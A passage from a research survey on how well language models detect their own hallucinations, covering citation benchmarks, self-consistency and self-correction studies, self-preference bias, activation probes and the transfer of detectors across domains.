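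A smaller Llama model, combined with a second test based on word probabilities, came within half a point of the raters' score for ChatGPT, although ChatGPT was better at judging individual claims. The Llama checker's score was close because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections largely cancelled out, as they did in the Hargreaves biography. The error rate of under 2% that Min and colleagues report for their automatic method is the difference between two overall scores, so it doesn't mean that the method judges 98% of claims correctly.

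### Several turns, with and without search

HalluHard is a much harder test than biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, which are now easy for leading models. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and code. Another model writes two follow-up questions for each, so every conversation has three turns. The tested model has to cite a source for each factual claim, except in the coding questions. A claim counts as a hallucination if its citation is wrong or the source doesn't fully support it. A coding answer counts as a hallucination if it contains any invented package, import or function call.

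The table shows hallucination rates, in per cent, for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both ways. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same, with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
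| The same, with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

A true statement also fails if the cited source supports only part of it, so these rates don't mean that 60% of what Opus 4.5 wrote was false. Search halved Opus 4.5's average rate. With search, the rate rose in only two cases, by 2 points for GPT-5.2 on legal questions and by 3 points for Opus 4.5 on coding. Both increases are small enough to be chance.

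Search fixed citations more reliably than content. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a wrong reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share with content that the source didn't support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Opus 4.5, unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models differed because they chose different sources. GPT-5.2 more often found research papers, many of them PDFs that it couldn't open, while Claude cited more encyclopedia-style pages. When a model finds the right paper but describes it from memory, errors are hard to notice because the link works and the title fits. One model correctly cited SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but wrote that it covered "time-sensitive knowledge", although its creators had required answers that don't change over time.

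Min and colleagues had seen the same weakness in PerplexityAI in 2023. It called a baseball player the league's Pitcher of the Year, but Wikipedia listed him as Pitcher of the Week. Its citations didn't help readers spot such errors, because 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones had citations.

On the three subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose over the conversation. In the research conversations, between 4% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared later, and GPT-5.2 without reasoning had the highest rate. Fan and colleagues think the models were building on their earlier mistakes, which were still in the conversation. Chain-of-Verification hides the draft from the model to prevent this, but earlier turns can't easily be hidden in a chat. In coding, the rates fell in later turns, apparently because the questions became narrower.

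### Answers that change from day to day

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a benchmark that the British fact-checking charity started in 2026. For ten weeks, its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day. They scored the answers to 22 of the questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

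Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. But some chatbots gave different answers to the same question over time, and one abandoned a coherent answer. Chatbots also presented outdated policies and figures as current, or described a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

A consistency check would help with only the first problem. If a chatbot has given an outdated benefit rate every day for a month, the check might even flag its first correct answer as inconsistent.

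### Rejecting true events

Outdated knowledge can also make a checker reject a true claim. A model's training data often ends well before its release. According to Fan and colleagues, GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with training data that ended in September 2024, more than ten months earlier. If it relied on memory to check whether a package registered during that gap exists, it could wrongly conclude that the package doesn't.

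In a separate trial, Full Fact (2026) asked Grok whether the British prime minister had banned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, from the UK. Grok correctly answered no, but invented a quotation from Mamdani. After Full Fact published an article on the claim, Grok dropped the quotation but wrongly said Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. Full Fact doesn't explain the error, but a model relying on training data from before he took office would be likely to make it.

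A self-check based on memory, such as Chain-of-Verification, could even introduce this kind of error. A draft based on a news article might name the right mayor, but the model would then answer "Who is the mayor of New York?" wrongly from memory and change the draft to match.

A checker can reduce errors caused by outdated training data by comparing a claim's date with its own training cutoff and answering "can't tell" when the claim is newer. This works for dated events, but for an undated claim such as "Mamdani is the mayor", the checker would also need to know which facts are likely to have changed.

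Search helps only if the model finds reliable pages and bases its answer on them. Full Fact's trial recorded 39 major chatbot errors in five months. After the charity published its articles, some chatbots corrected themselves, while others repeated the error. One Gemini model correctly answered that Prince William had not challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities. It then claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to the sort of fake news articles that Full Fact often debunks.

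The trial probably overstates how often ordinary users see such errors. Full Fact used the companies' developer channels and chose claims that were already misleading people. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and reported that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI pointed out that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images and videos, so the chatbots may have had to judge some of them without seeing them.

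## Why do models miss their own mistakes?

When a model checks its own answer without outside help, it relies on the same knowledge that produced the answer, so it can state a fact it learned wrongly and then confirm it. Outdated training data is only one reason this can happen.

### Errors that repeat

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 30 wrong. For 20 of the 30, it gives the same wrong answer in every sample, and for the other 10 its answers vary. A consistency check flags only answers that vary, so it can catch at most 10 of the 30 errors. Taking more samples doesn't help. Even if the check flagged all 10 and none of the 70 right answers, 20 of the remaining 90 answers would be wrong, so the error rate would fall only from 30% to 22%.

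*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models repeat the same error. It counted an error as self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's most probable answer. On science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. If that trend continues, consistency checks will be able to catch a shrinking share of errors.

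The table shows how well different signals separated right answers from each kind of error for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions. All figures are AUROCs.

| Signal | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe combined with a second model's probe | 0.94 | 0.87 |

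The result for semantic entropy is almost true by definition, since repeated errors are those where the samples agreed. The drops for P(True) and the probe are more informative because neither method depends on sampling. They suggest that, inside the model, repeated errors also look more like right answers than other errors do.

A second model helps because it tends to make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. The combined probe in the table therefore also uses a second model's hidden states as that model reads the answer, though this means it is no longer purely a self-check. The second model doesn't have to be the more capable of the two, since a 3-billion-parameter model raised the AUROC for a 7-billion-parameter model from 0.825 to 0.845.

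A model can repeat its mistake when checking an answer it can't see, because whatever caused the mistake also affects the check. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested six small open models on questions about medical images. When a model re-solved a question it had got wrong, without seeing its first answer, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79.0% of cases.

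Shared knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because models sometimes produce the right answer and then fail to choose it. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025) examined the written reasoning of four models on Japanese riddles. Depending on the model, the right answer appeared in the reasoning for 5% to 39% of the riddles that model got wrong. Some of these may be passing mentions, since the count required only that the words appear.

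Jin and colleagues also found that a narrower question can bring out information that a general check misses. When a model's second answer differed from its first, they had it write a question about the one visual detail that would decide between the two. A fresh copy of the model then examined the image for that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but it also rejected 12.1% of the right ones.

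### Whether checking is easier than answering

Self-checks seem promising partly because many problems are easier to check than to solve. Finding two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but checking 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues more generally that producing an answer requires searching through many possibilities, while judging one does not. Anyone with a reliable checker could also find an answer by testing candidates until one passed, so the advantage of checking is that it avoids this search.

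This advantage depends on the task. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that producing an answer can be easier than checking one when many answers are correct. For example, drawing two networks with different structures is easy, because you can just give them different numbers of links. Telling whether two existing large networks differ in structure can be much harder.

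Recalling a fact may involve little search. A model that doesn't know who designed a bridge can't work out whether a proposed name is right. Researchers disagree about whether checking a fact is easier than recalling it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) argues that it is, but cites an earlier study that found no such advantage for one model on a set of factual questions.

### Early tests of self-correction

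In 2023, several papers reported that models could improve their answers by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that much of the improvement came from information a user wouldn't have. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer a question, criticise the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, they used an answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right. In the other, the model itself decided whether to keep its answer. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

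| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds, no key | Up to two rounds, with key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, multi-step facts | 26.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, multi-step facts | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

The answer key stops the model from changing right answers, so accuracy cannot fall. The common-sense questions have five options each. If GPT-3.5 had guessed twice among the other four options whenever it was wrong, it would have reached about 88% accuracy, close to the 89.7% in the table.

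Without the answer key, every score fell. GPT-3.5 kept about three-quarters of its answers to the maths problems, but when it made changes, it replaced right answers with wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. Asking for criticism may have caused some of the drop, much as telling GPT-3.5 that its code was wrong made it reject more correct programs. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo only to verify and explain its maths answers, accuracy fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question in 200.

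Huang and colleagues also showed that a poor first prompt can make self-correction look useful. In an earlier study, a model had to write text containing a given list of concepts, and revision raised its score from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues used a clearer prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and revision lowered its score to 75.1%.

These experiments tested detection and correction together. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested judging alone by having a model write several answers to a question and then choose the best. They compared the chosen answer's score with the score of an answer picked at random. Across 14 models and four tests, the model's choice beat the random pick by a statistically significant margin only twice, both times on trivia, by 3.2 points for LLaMA-2 70B and 2.1 for GPT-3.5.

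The gains could be small even if the models judged well, because a perfect judge can't beat random picking when the candidates are all right or all wrong. GPT-4-Turbo's answers to the maths problems were right 93.6% of the time before any choosing, so it had little room to improve. The models also chose much better on trivia when Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong candidates with answers to unrelated questions. They had trouble rejecting wrong answers that were plausible enough for a model to have written.

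Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues reviewed research up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) and found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves in general tasks through prompting alone. Models revised their answers well when they received reliable feedback, so the main obstacle was finding the error. Self-correction did work on tasks whose answers are easy to check. For example, a model can check a list one name at a time, as in Chain-of-Verification, or test whether an arithmetic expression equals 24.

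### How reliable a verdict has to be

A checker's verdicts can contain some information and still make answers worse. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had small open models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, solve each maths problem four times. When the answers disagreed, a checker read one solution for each answer and could overrule the majority. When the model checked its own solutions, accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points on all three tests. With the larger gpt-oss-120b as the checker and the same prompt, accuracy rose by 3.5 to 5.9 points.

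The reason is that the vote already provides evidence. On a development set of school maths problems, answers with three of the four votes were right 77.8% of the time, and answers with one vote 9.7% of the time. Choosing the single-vote answer over the majority makes sense only if the checker approves right answers much more often than wrong ones:

$$\frac{P(\text{approved}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{approved}\mid\text{wrong})} \;>\; \frac{0.778/0.222}{0.097/0.903}$$

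When the small models checked themselves, they approved right answers only 1.6 times as often as wrong ones. For gpt-oss-120b, the ratio was 47.5. In one self-check, a model correctly quoted the rule that a girl earns $4 for each mowing after the first four, then approved a solution that paid her for every mowing.

Agrawal and colleagues can't tell whether gpt-oss-120b did better because it was a different model or because it was a more capable one. It was about ten times as large as the next largest model, and its developer had trained it to reason before answering. It had also helped select half of the test problems, but the gains remained on the other half.

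Their method also accepts an answer without checking it when all four sampled answers agree. On JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions, 46.2% of these unanimous answers were wrong.

### Newer models that reason first

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 could check their own proofs. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and newer versions have since replaced all three. The models attempted 80 recent problems from mathematics competitions. Experts graded the 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions, and each model then graded the steps in its own solutions. On most problems, a model graded a larger share of its steps correctly than it had written correctly.

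Pandit and colleagues conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving, but a checker can match the solver's score without finding any errors. If six of ten steps are right, a checker that accepts all ten grades six correctly. To score higher than the solver, it only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones.

Balanced accuracy is more informative because a checker can't score well on it by accepting everything. On the solutions from all three models, GPT-5 scored 86.5%, Gemini 83.4% and Claude 70.6%. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering, scored 56.2%. The weaker checkers accepted nearly every step. The best scores are far higher than the early studies would suggest, although they measure checking in general and not only self-checks.

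Pandit and colleagues suggest that a model checking a series of steps needs time to work through them in order. When gpt-oss-120b reasoned for longer, the harmonic mean of its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on incorrect steps rose from 61% to 75%. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick judgements by the smaller gpt-oss-20b made almost no difference. The quick judgements may also have missed the same errors each time, which voting can't fix.

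Reasoning models' ability to check answers is still linked to their ability to solve problems. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that these models caught errors more reliably on easier problems. They therefore miss a larger share of errors on hard problems, where wrong answers are most likely.

### Bias towards the model's own answers

Models might also judge their own answers more leniently than other models' answers. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ 32B identified flawed reasoning 44.1% of the time when another model had written it, but only 17.3% of the time when the reasoning was its own.

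In a more careful comparison, Jin and colleagues had six models each judge wrong answers from all six, without telling them which model had written each answer. They then adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were still between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher when the judge had written it. For example, a judge that accepted half of another model's errors would accept about 70% to 90% of comparable errors of its own.

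This doesn't show that the models recognised their own writing. They may have accepted the answers they found most probable, whoever wrote them. Some models' errors are also harder for any checker to spot. In Pandit and colleagues' experiment, Gemini caught the smallest share of errors in its own proofs, but GPT-5 also had the most trouble with them.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) compared a model's verdicts on its own answers with its verdicts on wrong answers that the researchers supplied. The model tended strongly to say "yes" when judging its own answers. This tendency was not fixed, since the model changed its verdict in 75% of trials with a plausible wrong answer and 99% with an unrelated one. However, the supplied answers differed from the model's own in both content and apparent author, so either difference could explain the change.

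Separating the two requires showing the same error under different names. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, did this by inserting an identical mistake either into the user's message or into the model's own reply, and then letting the model continue. When the user's message stated that 1 + 1 is 3, one model corrected it. When the same statement appeared in the model's reply, it simply stopped. Tsui measured the difference as a "blind spot":

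$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{share corrected in the model's reply}}{\text{share corrected in the user's message}}$$

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its correction rate drops when errors are in its own replies instead of users' messages. For example, a model that corrects 80% of the errors in users' messages and 20% of the same errors in its own replies has a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. These models must have had the relevant knowledge, because they corrected the same errors in users' messages.

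Tsui traces the blind spot to the training examples. Ordinary training conversations rarely contain words such as "wait" or "but" that introduce a correction, while the reasoning examples used for newer models often contain dozens. Models trained to reason had a small blind spot or even a negative one, meaning they corrected their own replies slightly more often. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot of the ordinary models by 89.3% on average. But every test item contained an error, so the tests didn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

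The blind spot also concerns whether a model corrects errors without being asked, so a self-check that presents the answer in a new prompt and asks for a verdict already avoids part of the problem. To estimate how much the blind spot matters for real mistakes, Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models then caught 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Some of those corrections may have come from having a second chance rather than from the change of author. The models could have missed the rest because they lacked the necessary knowledge, so the large blind spot for inserted errors doesn't mean that most real mistakes would disappear if a model treated its answers as someone else's.

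### Familiarity, and what probes measure

A model might also accept an answer because it seems familiar. It may have been trained on thousands of pages about a famous scientist that never mention her birthday, and the familiar name could make an invented date look reliable. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, lists familiarity and fluency among the cues that may influence a model's verdict, though the study doesn't test them separately. Lu also cites evidence that the model's internal activations during some factual errors resemble those during successful recall.

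A model's verdict usually agrees with the truth, so a probe trained to predict correctness could succeed by predicting the verdict instead. For example, if a model's verdicts had a balanced accuracy of 75%, a probe that reproduced them would have an AUROC of 0.75 without adding any information about the truth.

Lu tested this on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using maths problems and questions about film actors. Each model answered every question eight times. Lu kept the questions with both right and wrong answers, picked one of each, and asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct. Only answers with confident verdicts remained, which gave four groups:

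| | Model accepts the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

A probe should score group B above group C if it measures correctness, and the reverse if it measures the model's opinion.

Lu first built a simple probe from the average difference in activations between right and wrong answers, without using the model's verdicts. When built on one subject and applied to the other, the probe tended to score wrong answers the model had judged right (C) above right answers it had judged wrong (B). This happened in all eight combinations of model and subject, and the chance of a C answer scoring higher than a B answer ranged from 0.57 to 0.87. So although the probe was built from correct labels, its scores tended to match the model's verdicts when the two disagreed.

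Lu then separated the two influences. If μ is the average activation in each group, the directions associated with opinion and correctness are

$$W_{\text{opinion}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_A-\mu_B)+(\mu_C-\mu_D)\big] \qquad W_{\text{correct}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_A-\mu_C)+(\mu_B-\mu_D)\big]$$

Each direction averages over the other influence, and the two add up to μ_A − μ_D, the difference between the groups where opinion and truth agree. On the other subject, the opinion direction predicted the model's verdicts with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction predicted the truth with AUROCs of only 0.17 to 0.44, so it too usually ranked accepted wrong answers above rejected right ones. The correctness direction also beat chance in only one of eight tests on new questions from the same subject, so the change of subject doesn't fully explain the low scores.

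These results come from selected cases in which the model was confident and its verdict was wrong, so they don't show how often probes fail on ordinary output, where the verdict is usually right. Lu also tested only simple directions in the activations, and a more flexible probe might pick out correctness better. Obeso and colleagues' probes give some reason to think so, since they detected errors in long answers much better than the models' own verdicts did.

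## Does a self-check built for one domain work in another?

A developer who has fitted a probe or chosen a cut-off on trivia questions may want to use it on summaries or code. In code, the typical error might be an infinite loop instead of a wrong date, and the answer may be a whole program instead of a name. Errors may also be much rarer or more common in the new domain. The activations that accompany them may differ too, so the pattern the probe was fitted to detect may no longer occur.

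Earlier results suggest that these changes matter. Ji and colleagues' predictor of hallucination risk transferred poorly between tasks. Even P(True), which needs no training, worked much better on one of Phalod's tests than on the other for the same model.

### The share of wrong outputs

Suppose a checker catches 80% of wrong outputs and falsely flags 10% of right ones, and that both rates stay the same in every domain. Its precision still depends on how common errors are. If c is the share of errors caught, f the false-alarm rate and π the share of outputs that are wrong, then

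$$\text{precision} = \frac{c\,\pi}{c\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

The table applies this checker to 1,000 outputs in three domains.

| Share of outputs wrong | Wrong outputs flagged | Right outputs flagged | Precision | Share of accepted outputs still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 20 | 98 | 17% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 320 | 60 | 84% | 13% |
| 93% | 744 | 7 | 99% | 75% |

In the first domain, about five in six warnings are false, and users would probably start to ignore them. In the last domain, nearly every warning is correct, but three-quarters of the outputs that pass the check are wrong.

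The lowest and highest shares of hallucinated answers come from *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), which tested six detection methods on four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each model answered 50 questions from each of three datasets. By Cherif's automatic labels, the models hallucinated in 2.5% of answers to ARC-Challenge (5 of 200), 74% of answers to Natural Questions (real Google searches) and 93% of answers to TruthfulQA. The 2.5% is surprisingly low for such small models, so the ARC-Challenge labels may have been too lenient.

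Cherif chose the cut-off that gave the best F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on one dataset and applied it to the others. Cut-offs chosen on TruthfulQA had an average F1 of 0.82 on Natural Questions but only 0.06 on ARC-Challenge. A rule that flagged every answer would have scored 0.85 and 0.05 respectively, so the 0.82 doesn't show that the cut-offs transferred. They were probably flagging almost every answer, which gives a high F1 only when most answers are wrong.

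If only the share of wrong outputs changes, the correction is simple. A checker that gives calibrated probabilities of error can multiply the odds by the ratio of the new and old base odds:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

For example, a 60% chance of error in a domain where 40% of outputs are wrong becomes about 5% in a domain where 2.5% are wrong. The developer only needs to estimate the share of wrong outputs in the new domain, which can be done with a small labelled sample.

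This correction doesn't help if the signal itself changes. In Cherif's tests, semantic entropy was slightly higher for wrong answers than for right ones on TruthfulQA, as expected (AUROC 0.55). On ARC-Challenge it was usually higher for right answers (0.30, based on only five errors). Cherif reversed the score for both sets, which helped on ARC-Challenge and hurt on TruthfulQA.

### Code in a new benchmark or a new language

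*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* by Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) reports the most detailed test for code. Two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote up to ten programs per problem and gave a one-word verdict on each. The researchers labelled the programs by running tests. The problems came from LiveCodeBench (LCB), which has competitive programming puzzles, and BigCodeBench (BCB), which has practical tasks that use software libraries. For some LCB problems, the models also wrote programs in C++ and Java.

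The balanced accuracy of the verdicts ranged from 57% to 74%, and whether a model accepted too many programs or too few depended on the model and benchmark. Qwen3-Coder accepted 72% of its BCB programs, although only 40% passed the tests. On LCB, gpt-oss accepted 45% of its programs, although 80% passed. The researchers had made gpt-oss answer without its usual reasoning. When they let it reason on a sample of 498 programs, its balanced accuracy rose from 62% to 68%, and it used about 1,100 more tokens per program.

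Campos and colleagues then asked how well other signals could predict program correctness (whether the program passes its tests) and verdict correctness (whether the model judged the program correctly). If a model rejects a faulty program, the verdict is correct although the program isn't. Someone deciding which programs to test needs to predict program correctness, while someone deciding when to trust the model as a reviewer needs to predict verdict correctness.

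They compared six predictors:

- Confidence is the probability of the model's verdict or, for program correctness, the probability of "Yes".
- EigenScore measures how much the hidden states vary across several programs for the same problem.
- An ordinary probe predicts correctness from the hidden state at the point where the model gives its verdict.
- LAT finds the main direction in which the hidden states of passing and failing programs differ.
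- Counterfactual simulation copies part of one program's hidden state into the model's runs on 16 other programs, and measures how consistently their verdicts change to match.
- A value probe reads the same part of the hidden state directly, without copying it.

The last two predictors need to know which part of the hidden state controls the verdict. To find it, the researchers looked for six directions, the columns of a matrix R, such that replacing one run's values along those directions also transferred the verdict:

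$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + RR^{\top}\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

The table shows AUROCs for Qwen3-Coder. An arrow means the researchers fitted the predictor on LCB and tested it on BCB. EigenScore is missing because it scores whole problems, and the researchers used LAT only for program correctness.

| Predictor | Verdict: LCB | Verdict: LCB → BCB | Verdict: same language | Verdict: new language | Program: LCB | Program: LCB → BCB | Program: same language | Program: new language |
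|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.672 | 0.552 | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.815 | 0.650 | 0.759 | 0.755 |
| Probe | 0.699 | 0.480 | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.844 | 0.656 | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| LAT | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 0.844 | 0.580 | 0.807 | 0.799 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.692 | 0.453 | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.839 | 0.644 | 0.848 | 0.806 |
| Value probe | 0.740 | 0.485 | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.838 | 0.642 | 0.861 | 0.810 |

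For verdict correctness, the ordinary probe's score fell from 0.699 to 0.480 when it moved to BCB, slightly worse than guessing. Changing the programming language lowered the score less, from 0.761 to 0.668. The language test used the same pool of problems in all three languages, so the tasks stayed similar while the code changed.

The drops for program correctness are similarly large, but mostly because BCB is harder for every predictor. The probe fitted on LCB fell from 0.844 to 0.656 on BCB, where a probe fitted on BCB itself reached only 0.688, so the transfer accounts for only about 0.03 of the fall. For verdict correctness, a probe fitted on BCB reached 0.639, so the transfer accounts for about 0.16 of that drop.

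When tested on a new language, the value probe predicted whether Qwen3-Coder's verdicts were correct better than the best method that didn't use the verdict directions, by 0.042 on average. It had no such advantage when predicting whether programs were correct, or when used on gpt-oss. In some layers of gpt-oss, copying the six values transferred the verdict more than 90% of the time, but a probe on those values performed close to chance when the language changed. The directions controlled the model's answer but didn't show whether it was right. Similarly, Lu's probes tended to follow the model's opinion.

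### Hard problems and bad programs

A predictor can have a high AUROC without distinguishing correct from incorrect programs for the same problem. Suppose a model writes ten programs for an easy problem, nine of them correct, and ten for a hard problem, one of them correct. A score that gives every program for the easy problem 0.9 and every program for the hard problem 0.1 has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 programs. But it can't help a developer choose among the ten programs for either problem, because they all have the same score.

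Campos and colleagues therefore also calculated AUROC within each problem, comparing only programs that try to solve the same task. With a new language, all the predictors of program correctness scored between 0.58 and 0.64 within problems, compared with 0.67 to 0.81 across pooled problems.

A probe that read Qwen3-Coder's hidden state at the end of the problem description, before the model had written any code, reached a pooled AUROC of 0.891, compared with 0.886 for a probe that read the state after the finished program. But when comparing programs written for the same problem, the early probe scored 0.514, where chance is 0.5, so it had learned almost only which problems Qwen3-Coder tends to fail.

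For gpt-oss, the finished program mattered more. When the language stayed the same, the later probe scored 0.772 within problems, so it could often pick out the better program. But the trained predictors lost most of this ability in a new language.

Recognising hard problems is still useful because it shows where to focus testing. It may also explain why predictors of program correctness transferred between benchmarks, since the benchmarks could share many of the features that make a problem hard.

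Measuring agreement among samples didn't solve the transfer problem either. EigenScore does this without any fitted parts, so it has no learned rule that could fail in a new domain, but its scores still varied between benchmarks. When used to predict whether at least half the programs for a problem would pass, it scored 0.504 on LCB and 0.658 on BCB for Qwen3-Coder. For gpt-oss, it scored higher on LCB (0.660) than on BCB (0.518).

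### Probes in new subjects

Earlier work identified "hallucination neurons", fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers, whose activity predicts wrong answers to trivia questions. Some researchers hoped that a single set of neurons would signal hallucination on any subject. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested this idea on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and six subjects: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and code. They measured each neuron's contribution as its activation times the size of its outgoing weights. For each subject, they fitted a classifier that selected a small number of neurons, then tested it on all six.

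The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the subject they were fitted on and 0.563 on a different one. Across the models, the drop ranged from 0.16 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.29 for Phi-3.5. Some classifiers did worse than guessing, which scores 0.5. For Nemotron-4B, one fitted on code scored 0.21 on moral judgement.

The code results are weak evidence about programs that a model writes itself, because the task was only to say whether a given function had a security flaw. Even classifiers fitted on that task averaged 0.585, so there is little reason to expect them to work on other subjects. The main result holds without code. Across the other five subjects, classifiers average 0.82 on the subject they were fitted on and 0.59 on a different one.

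Law and science were the main exception. Classifiers fitted on science averaged 0.722 on law, and those fitted on law averaged 0.698 on science. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the classifiers transferred because both subjects require structured reasoning. A simpler possible explanation is that both tests use multiple-choice questions, while the others ask for free answers, sentiment labels or yes-or-no judgements. Separating these explanations would require legal and scientific questions in several formats.

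The neurons also don't seem to cause the errors. Switching them off changed the hallucination rate by about 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

Probes can also appear to work because one kind of task produces more errors than another. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which people marked statements that the supplied material didn't support. Its three tasks are answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into prose. For Llama 2 7B, 86% of the data-to-prose responses contained a hallucination, compared with 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries.

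Researchers compared published detectors with a rule that marked every data-to-prose response as hallucinated and accepted everything else. With all tasks pooled, the rule had an AUROC of 0.712. Two kinds of probe scored 0.714 and 0.704, and two versions of ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses the model's internal activity, scored 0.733 and 0.746. Within individual tasks, the first version of ReDeEP scored only 0.64 on answers, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-prose responses. As with hard programming problems, much of the pooled score came from knowing which task the response belonged to. The task is easy to identify from the model's activations, and a simple probe recognized data-to-prose responses perfectly.

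Dubanowska and colleagues fitted detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Simple probes had reached 0.64 to 0.69 within individual RAGTruth tasks, so they had found some signal, but it didn't transfer to SQuAD.

### Checks that transferred

Methods with fewer fitted parts can lose less performance in a new domain. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that use attention weights, which measure how strongly a model draws on each earlier token as it processes the current one. Qwen3-8B read documents, questions and answers from the six sources in HaluBench, which include medical research and company accounts. It hadn't written the answers, so this wasn't strictly a self-check. The researchers adjusted each detector on one source and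 tested it on all six.

| Detector | Average AUROC lost on the other five sources |
|---|---|
| RAUQ | None to speak of (nothing to adjust) |
| INTRYGUE | At most 0.01 |
| Sink rate | 0.04 |
| LLM-Check | 0.05 |
| TOHA | 0.06 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.15 |

Lookback Lens selects up to ten of the model's attention components, and its score fell to 0.51 on other sources, about the same as guessing. RAUQ uses no labels, and INTRYGUE adjusts only how many components it includes, so a change of source can do little harm to either method.

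A detector that loses little performance when moved to a new domain can still fail in some domains. INTRYGUE scored about 0.9 on HaluEval, a general question-answering dataset, but only 0.38 to 0.41 on DROP, whose questions often require counting or arithmetic. Adjusting it on DROP didn't help, because it tended to rate correct answers there as more likely to be hallucinated than wrong ones, and the method has no setting that can reverse its score. No detector scored above 0.53 on the company accounts. RAUQ's scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.85.

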